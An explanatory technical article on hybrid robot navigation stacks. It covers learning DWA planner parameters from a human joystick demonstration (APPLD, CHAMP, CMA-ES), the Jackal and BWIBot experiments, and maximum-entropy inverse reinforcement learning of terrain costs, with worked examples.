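# Hybrid robot navigation: learned parameters and costs in classical planners, with human demonstration as fallback

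## What is a hybrid autonomy stack, and why keep a hand-built planner?

A hybrid autonomy stack is robot software in which learned components supply settings or costs and a hand-built planner issues the motion commands. A "stack" is the chain of programs that leads from a robot's sensors to its wheels. The hand-built part is a classical planner, an algorithm written entirely by engineers that computes a path or a motion command from a map, a goal and sensor readings. The learned part sets values the engineers left open, such as how fast the robot may go, how much room to leave around obstacles, and whether grass should cost more to cross than gravel. Where the robot does badly, a person can drive it by remote control, and the learned part can take new settings from a recording of that drive.

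The best documented stacks of this kind belong to a family called Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), from the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army Research Laboratory. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the family's first method in *APPLD* and tested it on the Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. Apart from the learning, the Jackal runs an ordinary navigation stack, so it is a good example of what such a stack does.

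### From laser scan to wheel command

The Jackal carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Software flattens the resulting point cloud into a two-dimensional scan of the distances to objects around the robot. The standard navigation package of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software, then adds the scan to a costmap, a grid around the robot in which each cell holds a penalty for driving there. Cells that contain an obstacle are forbidden. Cells within a certain distance of an obstacle, the inflation radius, have a higher penalty than open floor, so routes tend to stay away from walls.

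The global planner searches this kind of grid for a route to the goal. On the Jackal it uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the chain of cells with the lowest total cost between two points. A moving robot cannot always follow that route at its current speed, so the local planner uses the route, the costmap and the robot's speed to compute a forward speed and a rate of turn. The robot's motor controller converts these into wheel speeds. By default, ROS runs the local planner twenty times a second.

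The Jackal's local planner is the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), which dates from the 1990s. The "window" is the set of speeds and turn rates that the robot can reach within a short interval from its current motion. DWA searches only that set, and only for commands that still leave the robot able to stop safely (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996, *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*). *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) reports that it drove a robot named RHINO at up to 95 centimetres per second in crowded places.

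The ROS version runs as a short loop, which ROS Wiki's *dwa_local_planner* sets out. The planner samples pairs of forward speed and turn rate. For each pair it simulates where the robot would go if it held that command for a moment (1.7 seconds by default). It throws out every simulated path that hits an obstacle, scores the rest, sends the best pair to the motors and starts again. The score is a cost, and the lowest cost wins:

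cost = p × (distance from the route) + g × (distance to the local goal) + o × (highest obstacle cost along the path)

The planner measures both distances in metres from the end of the simulated path. Obstacle cost runs from 0 to 254. The weights p, g and o are settings, with defaults of 32, 24 and 0.01.

A robot is approaching a doorway slightly to its left. Driving straight on would leave it 0.20 metres off the route and 1.00 metre from the local goal, with a highest obstacle cost of 50, for a total of 6.4 + 24 + 0.5 = 30.9. A gentle left turn would leave it 0.05 metres off the route and 0.95 metres from the goal, but would pass closer to the door frame, with an obstacle cost of 150. Its total is 1.6 + 22.8 + 1.5 = 25.9, so the planner chooses the left turn because it has the lower total. The planner rejects a sharper left turn that would hit the frame without scoring it.

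With the default weights, even the highest obstacle cost adds only 2.54 to a path's total, about as much as straying 8 centimetres from the route. Keeping well clear of obstacles is therefore a mild preference that other terms can outweigh. But the planner also has a hard constraint: it rejects any path that would collide, however well that path scores otherwise. Much of the argument for keeping a classical planner rests on hard constraints like this.

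### Eight numbers that the planner leaves open

A planner parameter is a number that the algorithm needs and somebody has to supply. The ROS Wiki lists 32 of them for the DWA local planner. The APPL researchers adjusted seven of DWA's parameters and the costmap's inflation radius. They didn't change the parameters that describe the robot's body, such as its acceleration limits.

| Parameter | What it sets | Jackal's default |
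|---|---|---|
| max_vel_x | highest forward speed the planner may command | 0.50 m/s |
| max_vel_theta | highest turn rate it may command | 1.57 rad/s |
| vx_samples | how many forward speeds it tries | 6 |
| vtheta_samples | how many turn rates it tries | 20 |
| occdist_scale | weight on obstacle cost (o) | 0.10 |
| pdist_scale | weight on distance from the route (p) | 0.75 |
| gdist_scale | weight on distance to the local goal (g) | 1.00 |
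| inflation_radius | margin around obstacles | 0.30 m |

Two of these, the top speed and the number of turn rates, show why the right value depends on the place. In a tight corridor, nearly all commands lead into a wall. If the planner tries only a handful of turn rates, all of them may collide in simulation, even though a safe command exists. The planner therefore needs a finer search, which takes more computing time. With its default settings, the Jackal compares 6 × 20 = 120 pairs of speed and turn rate; the settings that Xiao and colleagues learned for the corridor use 8 × 59 = 472. The Jackal also halts when no new command arrives for a quarter of a second, so a search that takes longer produces stop-and-go driving. The corridor settings compensate for the extra computation with a lower top speed, 0.25 metres per second. In open space, most commands are safe, so 18 turn rates are enough,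 and the learned top speed is 1.59 metres per second, more than three times the default.

Keeping one setting throughout worked badly in the Jackal's maze, which had four areas: a passage with curved walls, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and an open space. With the manufacturer's default parameters, the robot failed in 8 of 10 runs through the corridor. It got stuck, began the package's built-in recovery manoeuvres and hit something during them. It always made it through the open space, but took 15 seconds where a human driver took 7. A single compromise setting, which the researchers' learning method found for the entire maze, did far worse. It failed in 9 of 10 runs in the curved passage and in all 10 in both the obstacle field and the corridor.

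That last result is weaker than it looks as evidence against fixed settings in general. The method chose the compromise to match the human's speeds and turns over the whole drive, not to get the robot through. The result was a top speed of 1.55 metres per second with only 3 turn rates, a combination few engineers would have accepted. The default completed every run in the other three areas. Still, its top speed of 0.50 metres per second was too slow for the open space, its 20 turn rates were apparently too few for the corridor, and it is hard to raise both numbers on a small onboard computer.

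Finding good values by hand takes time and knowledge. Zheng's *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) has separate parts on velocity and acceleration, the global planner, the local planner, the costmap, localisation and recovery behaviour, and the right values in one part depend on the values in the others. Someone who raises the number of samples without knowing about the quarter-second limit will see the robot stutter and won't know that the change caused it. Roboticists at the University of Texas spent several days of trial and error getting a second robot, the BWIBot, to drive in relatively straight lines down a hallway, and such tuning produces only one set of values for one kind of place.

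### Where learning can enter

A little notation makes the alternatives easier to compare. Xiao and colleagues write the planner as a function

a = G(x; θ)

Here x is the robot's current state (its position, sensor readings and goal), and θ (theta) is the set of planner parameters, the eight numbers in the table. G is the algorithm, and its output a is the action, a forward speed and a turn rate. In a purely classical stack, an engineer sets θ once, and it stays fixed while x changes. Learning can supply the costs that G takes as part of x, supply θ, or replace G.

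Learned costs change how strongly a planner prefers or avoids different kinds of ground. A laser scan shows where a robot cannot go, but it gives little indication of whether the robot should prefer the road to the verge, and setting such preferences by hand for each map cell is tedious. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* describes how researchers at the Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University taught a robot to stay near the edge of a road, or to move covertly with buildings as cover. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from human driving the costs that would make that driving sensible. The method suits preferences about where to go and leaves the planner's rule against collisions unchanged. It depends on the robot recognising what it sees, because a learned cost for grass is useless if the robot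 mistakes grass for gravel.

Learned parameters change how the planner searches and what it weighs. APPL takes this approach, and its main advantage is that there are few values to learn. *APPL* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares a few planner parameters with the thousands or millions of weights in a neural network that drives by itself. The learning method doesn't need information about what the parameters mean or how G works internally; it only needs to run the planner and observe the output. The drawback is that it can select only among behaviours that G can produce. For example, DWA tests one constant command at a time, so no value of θ will let it plan to leave a dead end by reversing, turning round and then driving forward.

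End-to-end learning has no such ceiling, because it replaces G with a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to a. A hand-built planner relies on its designers' simplifications, and if those are wrong for crowds or tall grass, tuning will not correct them. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of planning among moving obstacles, traces the weaknesses of classical methods to hand-crafted costs, manually tuned parameters and simplified models of how others will move. It credits direct learning with fast and compact decisions, but finds its generalisation, interpretability and safety guarantees limited. Xiao and colleagues add that direct learning needs a lot of data, often millions of training steps, and cite a robot called BADGR that flipped over while exploring on its own. They also wrote in 2021 that end-to-end systems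 either failed to beat classical navigation or had never been compared with it, though that judgement is now five years old and they had a competing design.

The survey's reasons for keeping a classical planner are more modest: its rules are open to inspection, and it has explicit mechanisms for safety and feasibility. Its authors do not think that adding learned settings is free of risk, either. A planner with a learned helper, they note, is sensitive to the quality of what the helper supplies and to how well it generalises. (Their label for such a planner is "learning-augmented". They reserve "hybrid" for stacks in which a learned module makes navigation decisions alongside a classical one, a narrower use of the word than the common one.)

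### Over the planner or underneath it?

The learning component in these stacks affects the wheels only through the planner, but the wording used for them can suggest that the network drives and the planner assists. *Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL)*, the project web page by Xiao, Warnell and colleagues, places the learning component "on top of existing navigation systems", and their papers accordingly call the planner "underlying". The learning component could equally be described as underneath the planner.

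Both pictures fit the same loop. At each time step, the learned component, which the researchers call a parameter policy and write as π, reads the robot's state x and outputs θ. The planner then uses that θ to compute the action, so the whole stack calculates a = G(x; π(x)). (In its general form, π also reads the previous θ.) The learned component is "over" the planner in the sense that it runs first and sets the planner's inputs. The planner runs last and computes every command that reaches the motors.

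### The promise

The U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020) made the case for the design to the public. In it, Garrett Warnell, an Army researcher and co-author of *APPLD*, said that the deployed system keeps the benefits of classical navigation, "such as optimality, explainability and safety", while also becoming adaptable. His colleague Jonathan Fink added that anyone used to a video game controller could teach the robot. The technical papers claim that the stack "inherits" safety and explainability because learning changes only the parameters θ and not the planner G.

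Optimality is not a reason to keep a hand-built planner. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost route on its grid, but DWA finds only the best of the few hundred commands it samples. Ögren and Leonard (2003), in *A Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, call the method "safe by construction" but point out that cases can be constructed in which it never reaches the goal.

The safety claim holds only if G is safe for every θ that the learned part might choose, not just for the manufacturer's θ. None of the eight parameters switches off the rule against colliding paths, which supports the claim. But one of them, the inflation radius, is the safety margin, and the learned setting for the passage with curved walls cut it from 0.30 metres to 0.19.

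A hybrid stack is still partly explainable. ROS can publish the planner's cost grid with the components of each cell's score, so an engineer can find out why the robot turned left. But the grid doesn't show why π, a neural network, chose the θ that the planner was using.

Fink's description calls for repair by ordinary people. The driver who taught the Jackal roughly fits, having played video games but not knowing the inner workings of DWA, though the driver also co-wrote the paper.

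## How can one human drive teach a planner its settings?

A person who drives a robot well shows how it should move, but the drive is recorded as speeds and turn rates, not as planner settings such as the inflation radius or the number of samples. Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning from Demonstration (APPLD), which Xiao and colleagues tested on the Jackal, runs the planner on the recorded sensor data with many different settings and keeps the settings that produce commands closest to the driver's.

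A recent successor, *APPLV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the trials by training a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text) to copy planner parameters directly. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it requires training data that already includes parameter values. Those values came from an expert's hand-written rules and from an earlier learned policy. A joystick recording doesn't include parameter values, so APPLD has to search for them.

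### Cutting the drive into contexts

The driver took the Jackal through the maze once, in 52 seconds, with an Xbox controller, trying to be quick but safe. The driver followed behind the robot and so had a different view of the maze from the robot's LiDAR. Meanwhile the software logged every joystick command and everything that the navigation package received. The result is a list of moments

D = {(x₁, a₁, t₁), …, (x_N, a_N, t_N)}

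where x is the robot's state, a is the human's action and t is the time.

The driver's style changed with the surroundings, and no single set of parameters reproduces all of it. APPLD therefore cuts the recording into contexts, stretches in which one set of parameters is enough. The researchers made the cuts with CHAMP. *Online Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Articulated Motion Models*, by Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, developed this algorithm to detect when an object starts to move in a new way, such as a stapler whose arm swings freely and then locks. On the Jackal, CHAMP received the mean and standard deviation of the LiDAR distances, and the human's speed and turn rate. Where a corridor opens into a hall, for example, the distances jump and the driver speeds up.

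CHAMP is a Bayesian method, so it weighs how well a set of cuts fits the data against how plausible those cuts were beforehand. It fits a simple statistical model to each candidate segment and scores the fit:

score = ln(likelihood of the data under the fitted model) − ½ d ln(n)

Here d is the number of free parameters in the model and n is the number of data points in the segment. The second term penalizes complexity. Each extra segment adds a model and another penalty, so a cut has to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. CHAMP also assumes a typical segment length and enforces a minimum, which keeps a single odd reading from becoming a context. It then picks the most probable set of cuts without needing the number specified in advance. When Niekum and colleagues ran it on five-segment artificial data, it found the right number of segments in all 100 trials and placed every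 cut within two time steps of the true one.

CHAMP split the Jackal's drive into four segments, one for each area of the maze. This was a fairly easy case because the researchers had built the maze from four visibly different areas. The typical segment length is a setting that Niekum and colleagues suggest adjusting if the algorithm cuts too often or too rarely, so a little of the tuning is now done in the segmenter instead of the planner. CHAMP also treats each segment as independent of the ones before it, so a drive through a corridor, a hall and a second corridor would probably yield three contexts, and APPLD would learn corridor settings twice. Xiao and colleagues mention clustering similar contexts to speed up learning, but leave it to future work.

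### Finding the setting behind the commands

For each context k, with its share D_k of the recording, APPLD looks for the parameters

θ*_k = argmin_θ Σ ‖a − G(x; θ)‖_H, summed over every (x, a) in D_k

where "argmin" means the θ that makes the sum smallest. G(x; θ) is the command that the planner would have issued in the human's place, and a is what the human did. The expression ‖v‖_H stands for vᵀHv, a weighted sum of squares, in which H sets how much an error in speed counts against an error in turning. Xiao and colleagues weighted the two equally. An error of 0.1 metres per second therefore costs as much as one of 0.1 radians per second, though the two may matter very differently to the robot.

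Fitting a system to a demonstrator's actions in this way is called behaviour cloning. It usually means training a neural network to issue the same commands as the demonstrator, but APPLD changes only the planner's parameters.

This made-up example uses three moments from one context. With setting A, the planner has a higher top speed but tries fewer turn rates than with setting B. Each pair gives speed in metres per second, then turn rate in radians per second.

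| Moment | Human | Planner with A | Squared error | Planner with B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.30, 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.16 | | 0.03 |

At moment 2, setting A's speed is off by 0.20 and its turn rate by 0.30, so its squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Setting B has the lower total, so APPLD ranks it above A.

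In the real comparison, the joystick produces commands much more often than the planner does, so APPLD pairs each human command with the planner's latest output from the preceding quarter of a second. The Jackal halts after the same interval without a new command. If the planner produced no output in that interval, APPLD counts its command as zero speed and zero turn. Suppose that B's finer search had run late at moment 3. Its error there would be 0.40² + 0.10² = 0.17, and its total would rise to 0.19, higher than A's. The loss therefore discourages settings that the computer cannot keep up with. The search for settings ran on a laptop, however, so it presumably penalised the laptop's delays rather than those of the robot's onboard computer.

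### Why the search needs no gradients

Training a neural network relies on gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. A planner like DWA doesn't provide useful gradients because it picks one command from a finite list. A slight change in a cost weight usually leaves the chosen command, and therefore the loss, unchanged. When a change is large enough to switch the command, the loss jumps. Two of the eight parameters are also whole numbers, so they can't be changed by small amounts.

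Xiao and colleagues used an optimiser that copes with such a landscape, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains, the algorithm keeps a cloud of guesses and moves the cloud. In each round it draws a batch of candidates

θ_j ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size, and N(0, C) a bell-shaped random scatter whose shape depends on the covariance matrix C. For every candidate, APPLD replays the context through the planner and computes the loss. CMA-ES ranks the candidates, moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, and adjusts σ and C so that the next batch spreads further in directions that have paid off.

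CMA-ES uses only the order of the losses. In the example above, it would respond the same way if A had scored 16 instead of 0.16. It also doesn't use the parameters' meanings, so relabelling the top speed "parameter 1" and the inflation radius "parameter 8" would not change the search. The matrix C is useful because planner parameters interact. Trying more turn rates may help only if the top speed is also lowered, and C lets the cloud stretch along that diagonal.

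Hansen cautions that the method can still end in a local optimum, a setting that is better than those near it but worse than one further away. The optimiser needs no knowledge of robotics, but the researchers supplied some by choosing which eight parameters to tune and giving each a lower and an upper limit. The search started halfway between the limits rather than at the manufacturer's defaults.

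For the Jackal, the search took about eight hours on one laptop with 16 parallel threads. It produced these settings:

| Parameter | Default | Curved passage | Obstacle field | Corridor | Open space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (m/s) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.59 |
| Top turn rate (rad/s) | 1.57 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Forward speeds tried | 6 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Turn rates tried | 20 | 42 | 53 | 59 | 18 |
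| Weight on obstacle cost | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Weight on distance from route | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Weight on distance to local goal | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Inflation radius (m) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Xiao and colleagues find many of these values intuitive. In the curved passage, a high weight on the route and a small inflation radius keep the robot on a straight line, so it doesn't swerve at every bulge in the walls. In the obstacle field, the planner searches more finely and gives obstacles more weight.

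Such readings need some care. Multiplying all three weights by the same number doesn't change which command DWA picks, so only their ratios matter. The ratio of obstacle weight to goal weight is highest in the open space (0.40 / 0.27, or about 1.5) and about 0.6 in the obstacle field. This may be because obstacle cost seldom affects which command DWA picks in open space, so many values fit the recording about equally well and the search settled on one of them. That seems likelier than the driver worrying most about obstacles where there were fewest.

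### Recognising the context on the move

The four settings form a parameter library, a table with one set of parameters for each context. Xiao and colleagues write the lookup for context k as M(k) = θ*_k. To use the library when driving alone, the robot has to work out which context it is in without human commands.

Every recorded moment already has a label, namely the number c_i of the segment it came from. APPLD uses these labels to train a classifier f_φ, a two-layer neural network that reads the state x and gives each of the K contexts a score. Training picks the network weights φ that make the correct labels most probable:

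φ* = argmax_φ Σᵢ ln [ exp(f_φ(xᵢ)[cᵢ]) / Σ_c exp(f_φ(xᵢ)[c]) ]

The fraction turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. While the robot drives, the context predictor B takes the highest-scoring context at each of the last w moments and returns the most common one:

B(x_t) = mode { argmax_c f_φ(xᵢ)[c] : t − w < i ≤ t }

If w is 5 and the last five answers are corridor, corridor, open, corridor, corridor, the predictor returns "corridor". Without the vote, the one stray answer would briefly raise the permitted top speed from 0.25 to 1.59 metres per second while the robot is between two close walls. The vote also delays the change of settings when the robot does leave the corridor, because the predictor first needs three "open" answers out of five.

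The complete system computes a = G(x; M(B(x))), which is the general formula a = G(x; π(x)) with the parameter policy π limited to K fixed settings. Once the robot leaves the course it learned on, it may reach places unlike any that those settings were learned for, and the predictor still has to choose one of the K.

### The maze results

Xiao and colleagues ran each system ten times in each area and counted a failed run as 60 seconds. The table gives mean times in seconds with standard deviations. An asterisk marks means that include failed runs.

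| Area | Human driver | Default | One learned setting, no contexts | APPLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved passage | 12.10 | 30.20 ± 3.87 | 55.14 ± 13.84* | 9.39 ± 0.73 |
| Obstacle field | 9.00 | 12.32 ± 0.59 | 60.00 ± 0.00* | 7.69 ± 0.35 |
| Corridor | 24.06 | 49.52 ± 19.88* | 60.00 ± 0.00* | 19.11 ± 0.82 |
| Open space | 7.28 | 15.07 ± 0.61 | 15.08 ± 7.42 | 7.19 ± 0.42 |

APPLD completed every run. From start to goal it averaged 43 seconds, against the driver's 52.

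A higher speed limit explains only part of the gain over the default. In the curved passage, the learned top speed was 1.6 times the default, but the robot got through in less than a third of the default's time. In the corridor, APPLD halved the top speed, but the robot finished sooner on average because it no longer got stuck.

Each system's published matching loss only partly predicts how well the robot drives. APPLD has the lowest loss in every area, as expected, because it minimises the loss area by area. In the open space, the single learned setting has almost the same loss as APPLD (0.2094 against 0.2071) but takes twice as long. The robot was quick at first with this setting, but it had only three turn rates to choose from and could not home in on the goal. In the corridor, the single setting matches the human better than the default does (0.0566 against 0.0953), yet it failed more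 often.

The replay method may explain this. It computes what the planner would do at each point along the human's route, and the human was never stuck against a wall. When the planner drives, small errors can take the robot to places the recording does not cover, so test runs are needed even when the loss is low. The maze runs are good evidence that APPLD works on the course where it was trained, using one recording from one driver.

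### A second robot, and experts to beat

The maze experiment had no expert-tuned baseline, only the manufacturer's defaults. The second experiment had one because roboticists had already spent days tuning the BWIBot, a robot on a Segway base that drives around a computer science building at the University of Texas every day. Its local planner treats the planned path as an elastic band, rather than sampling commands as DWA does. Internal forces pull the band tight, and external forces push it away from obstacles.

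The author who had driven the Jackal also drove the BWIBot down a hallway for 17 seconds, aiming for smooth, straight motion at a speed suited to an office. CHAMP found no changepoints, so APPLD learned a single setting, which took about two hours.

| Parameter | Default | Experts | APPLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (m/s) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Top turn rate (rad/s) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Internal force gain | 1 | 3 | 0.52 |
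| External force gain | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Costmap weight | 10 | 15 | 15.36 |
| Matching loss | 0.1730 ± 0.0025 | 0.0940 ± 0.0095 | 0.0669 ± 0.0071 |

The experiment shows that the method carries over to another planner without modification, as expected from a black-box search. It is less convincing as evidence that APPLD outperforms experts, because the loss measures agreement with the drive that APPLD was fitted to, which the experts had never tried to match. Xiao and colleagues did not report travel times, since speed was not the aim, and they describe APPLD's motion on the real robot only as "qualitatively superior". The experiment used a single context, so it could not test switching between settings.

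APPLD cut the external force gain, which sets how strongly obstacles push the path away, to a fiftieth of the experts' value. A short drive along a uniform hallway has few situations that show what this force is for, so little kept the search from lowering the gain. The experts had tuned a robot for daily work around people and furniture, which is a broader goal than matching one drive well.

### Faster than the teacher, within limits

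The Jackal clearly beat its driver in three of the four areas. In the open space they effectively tied, at 7.19 seconds against 7.28. In its public account, the U.S. Army wrote that the trained system "often" finished faster than the human, which is about right. The driver made only one attempt, and a practised driver might have been quicker. Still, although imitators usually perform worse than their teachers, there is a good reason this kind of imitation can do better.

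In the harder parts of the maze, the driver sometimes stopped and started, or overshot. A neural network trained to copy the driver's commands could copy these mistakes too. APPLD learns eight planner settings that stay constant for a whole stretch of maze, so they cannot encode a hesitation at one particular bend. The planner can at best match what the driver did most of the time, and it computes each command from its own laser scan. APPLD therefore learns the driver's preferences about speed and clearance more than the driver's skill with a joystick.

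Those same preferences make the planner too slow when the teacher is cautious. If someone drives through a wide hall at 0.6 metres per second, a setting that makes the planner go at 1.5 has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81 at every moment, while a setting with a top speed of 0.6 has none. The loss does not reward arriving sooner, so the search picks the slow setting.

In their later journal article, Xiao and colleagues saw this happen on a different physical course, again with one of them driving. APPLD learned three contexts and cut the average time from 72.8 seconds with hand-tuned defaults to 43.2, but a version trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, was faster still. They attributed the gap partly to a driver who was "relatively conservative in some places", and wrote that the human's performance sets an upper bound on the learned parameters. That cannot be literally true,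 since the robot in the maze finished ahead of its driver. The limit applies to the speeds and margins the driver demonstrated, and a robot that keeps to them can still save time by driving more smoothly.

Because the authors did the driving themselves, it is also unclear how well the method works for the non-experts it is meant for. The journal article adds some evidence from a course with a narrow gap, where a driver identified only as "User 1" gave the demonstration. APPLD learned two contexts from it, and the average time fell from 30.2 seconds with the default settings to 12.5. None of these experiments compares drivers of different ability on the same course, so it is unknown how much a clumsy or timid demonstration would worsen the results. A poor demonstration is quick to repeat, but learning from the new one takes about two hours of computing per context, so the robot cannot benefit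 from it immediately.

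## How does inverse reinforcement learning tell a planner which ground to prefer?

None of the settings that APPLD learns distinguishes between kinds of ground. In the Jackal's costmap, a cell's cost depends only on its distance from the nearest obstacle, which is enough in a maze with one kind of floor. Outdoors, a laser scan can show a gravel road, a lawn and a patch of mud as equally clear, while tall grass that a vehicle could push through looks like a wall. A planner with only that scan takes the shortest clear route, even if it leads into the mud.

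An engineer can set terrain costs by hand, say 1 per metre for road, 3 for grass and 10 for mud. The ratios between them determine the route. With these numbers the planner accepts up to 3 metres of road to avoid 1 metre of grass, and it is hard to justify a limit of 3 rather than 2 or 5. John Rogers of the Army Research Laboratory told the journalist Berenice Baker that setting such costs was "very difficult, and hard to extend to new types of terrain". The right costs also change with the weather and the task. A flood can make last week's safest ground the worst, and a robot that has to stay hidden should avoid the open road that it would prefer for a delivery.

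### Working back from a drive to a price

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which some papers call inverse optimal control, infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that maximises it. For a planner, a reward is a cost with the sign changed. IRL looks for costs that make the driver's whole route a good choice, while APPLD looks for settings that make the planner issue the driver's commands moment by moment.

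Let ζ (zeta) stand for a route and f_k(ζ) for its feature count, the number of metres of ground type k along it. If w_k is the price per metre, the route costs

C(ζ) = Σ_k w_k f_k(ζ)

Simply asking for prices that make the human's route the cheapest doesn't work. If every price is zero, all routes tie for cheapest and any drive counts as optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating the driver as someone who picks routes with certain probabilities P(ζ). On average, those probabilities have to reproduce the driver's feature counts, written f̃_k:

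Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_k(ζ) = f̃_k

Many sets of probabilities pass this test. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread one, meaning the one with the largest −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), because anything less even would add a preference that the drives don't support. To find it, attach a multiplier w_k to each requirement and another, μ, to the rule that probabilities add up to one, then set the derivative for each route to zero:

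−ln P(ζ) − 1 − μ − Σ_k w_k f_k(ζ) = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(−C(ζ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−C) over all routes. The multipliers turn out to be the prices. Routes of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

It remains to find the prices that make the recorded drives most probable. The log-probability of a drive is −C(ζ) − ln Z, and its slope with respect to w_k is the number of metres of type k that the model predicts, E[f_k], minus the number that the human drove. Learning therefore repeats one small correction, with a step size η (eta):

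w_k ← w_k + η (E[f_k] − f̃_k)

Ground that the human used more than the model predicted becomes cheaper, and ground that the human used less becomes dearer.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by route A, 10 metres of road, or by route B, a shortcut over 6 metres of grass. Both prices start at 0.1 per metre, so A costs 1.0 and B costs 0.6. The probability of A is e^−1.0 / (e^−1.0 + e^−0.6), or 0.40. The model therefore predicts 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 metres of road and 0.60 × 6 = 3.6 metres of grass. The human takes A, which is 10 metres of road and no grass. With a step size of 0.01, the new prices are

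road: 0.1 + 0.01 × (4.0 − 10) = 0.04

grass: 0.1 + 0.01 × (3.6 − 0) = 0.136

| | Price of road | Price of grass | Cost of A | Cost of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After one step | 0.040 | 0.136 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

A planner that searches for the lowest-cost route would now choose the road. But if the human takes A every time, the corrections never stop, because the model always assigns B some probability. By the third step the cost of road is negative, and Dijkstra's algorithm does not work with negative costs. The learned values therefore need limits or rescaling before a planner can use them.

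A real map has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works with individual cells instead. It works backwards from the goal to find the probability of each move from each cell, then forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each cell. Multiplying each cell's expected visits by its value for feature k, and adding up the results, gives E[f_k]. Every correction involves solving a planning problem, which makes the method slow on large maps.

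The first large test used GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Ziebart and colleagues trained a model on these records to learn how strongly the drivers preferred each kind of road and turn. Given the start and end of trips left out of training, the model's most likely route matched 79 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 72 per cent for always predicting the fastest route.

### Road edges and cover

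Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2018) used the method on a Clearpath Husky ground robot in *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration*. Their 2022 paper, *Robot navigation from human demonstration: learning control behaviors with environment feature maps*, gives a fuller account with more field trials. The first behaviour they taught was to drive on the road but close to the grass, which keeps a small robot out of the way of larger vehicles.

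Assigning one weight to road and another to grass cannot express that preference. The Husky's software produced a yes-or-no grid for each feature, using LiDAR to detect obstacles and camera images to detect road and grass. The researchers added blurred copies of these grids, in which a cell's value rises as the feature gets nearer. With a weight on the blurred grass grid, the strip of road beside the grass can score better than the middle of the road. A search algorithm then finds the best route over the resulting map and passes it to the robot's ordinary navigation system, which approximates it with a path the wheels can follow.

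Six demonstrations at a paved junction in the woods were enough to learn how strongly the planner should prefer each type of ground. The researchers tested the learned planner between nine pairs of waypoints at a mock village with gravel and dirt roads. They measured the average distance from each point on the robot's path to the nearest point on a human's path. The learned planner stayed closer to the human's path than an obstacle-only planner did for eight of the nine pairs. For one of those pairs, the average distance was 3.6 metres, compared with 5.9 for the obstacle-only planner. For the ninth pair, the software detected no grass beside the road, and the robot drove off the road.

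The robot learned covert movement from four new demonstrations that kept close to buildings. The team recorded them, retrained and tested within the last few hours of its fieldwork. At the one test site, the robot's average distance from the human's path was 1.4 metres, against 5.2 for the obstacle-only planner. A third behaviour, avoiding danger zones marked on the map in advance, needed 12 demonstrations. The two planners' average distances from the human's path then differed by only 0.02 to 0.27 metres, but this measure barely reflects the most serious mistake, which is entering a danger zone. In one illustrated trial, the obstacle-only planner drove into a zone and the learned one went round.

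These trials show that a preference learned from a handful of drives can transfer to a new place, but not that learned terrain costs are better than hand-set ones, because the rival planner had no terrain costs at all. The road-edge and covert results also rely on GPS that was sometimes off by 2 or 3 metres near buildings, more than most of the differences between planners. Each trial began with a human driving the route, so the robot's map already contained ground that it would normally discover on the way.

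### A network in place of the weighted sum

A weighted sum adds a separate penalty for each feature. If grass is harmless on flat ground but slippery on a hillside, the sum cannot penalise grass only on slopes unless an engineer defines "grass on a slope" as another feature. A deep network can learn such combinations because it computes each cell's cost from all the features of that cell and its neighbours.

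The learning rule hardly changes. If c_s is the cost that the network gives cell s, and ψ (psi) stands for the network's weights, the chain rule gives the slope of the log-probability L:

∂L/∂ψ = Σ_s (E[visits to s] − human visits to s) × ∂c_s/∂ψ

The term in brackets is the same comparison of model and human as before, but for each cell. Standard neural network software computes the last term.

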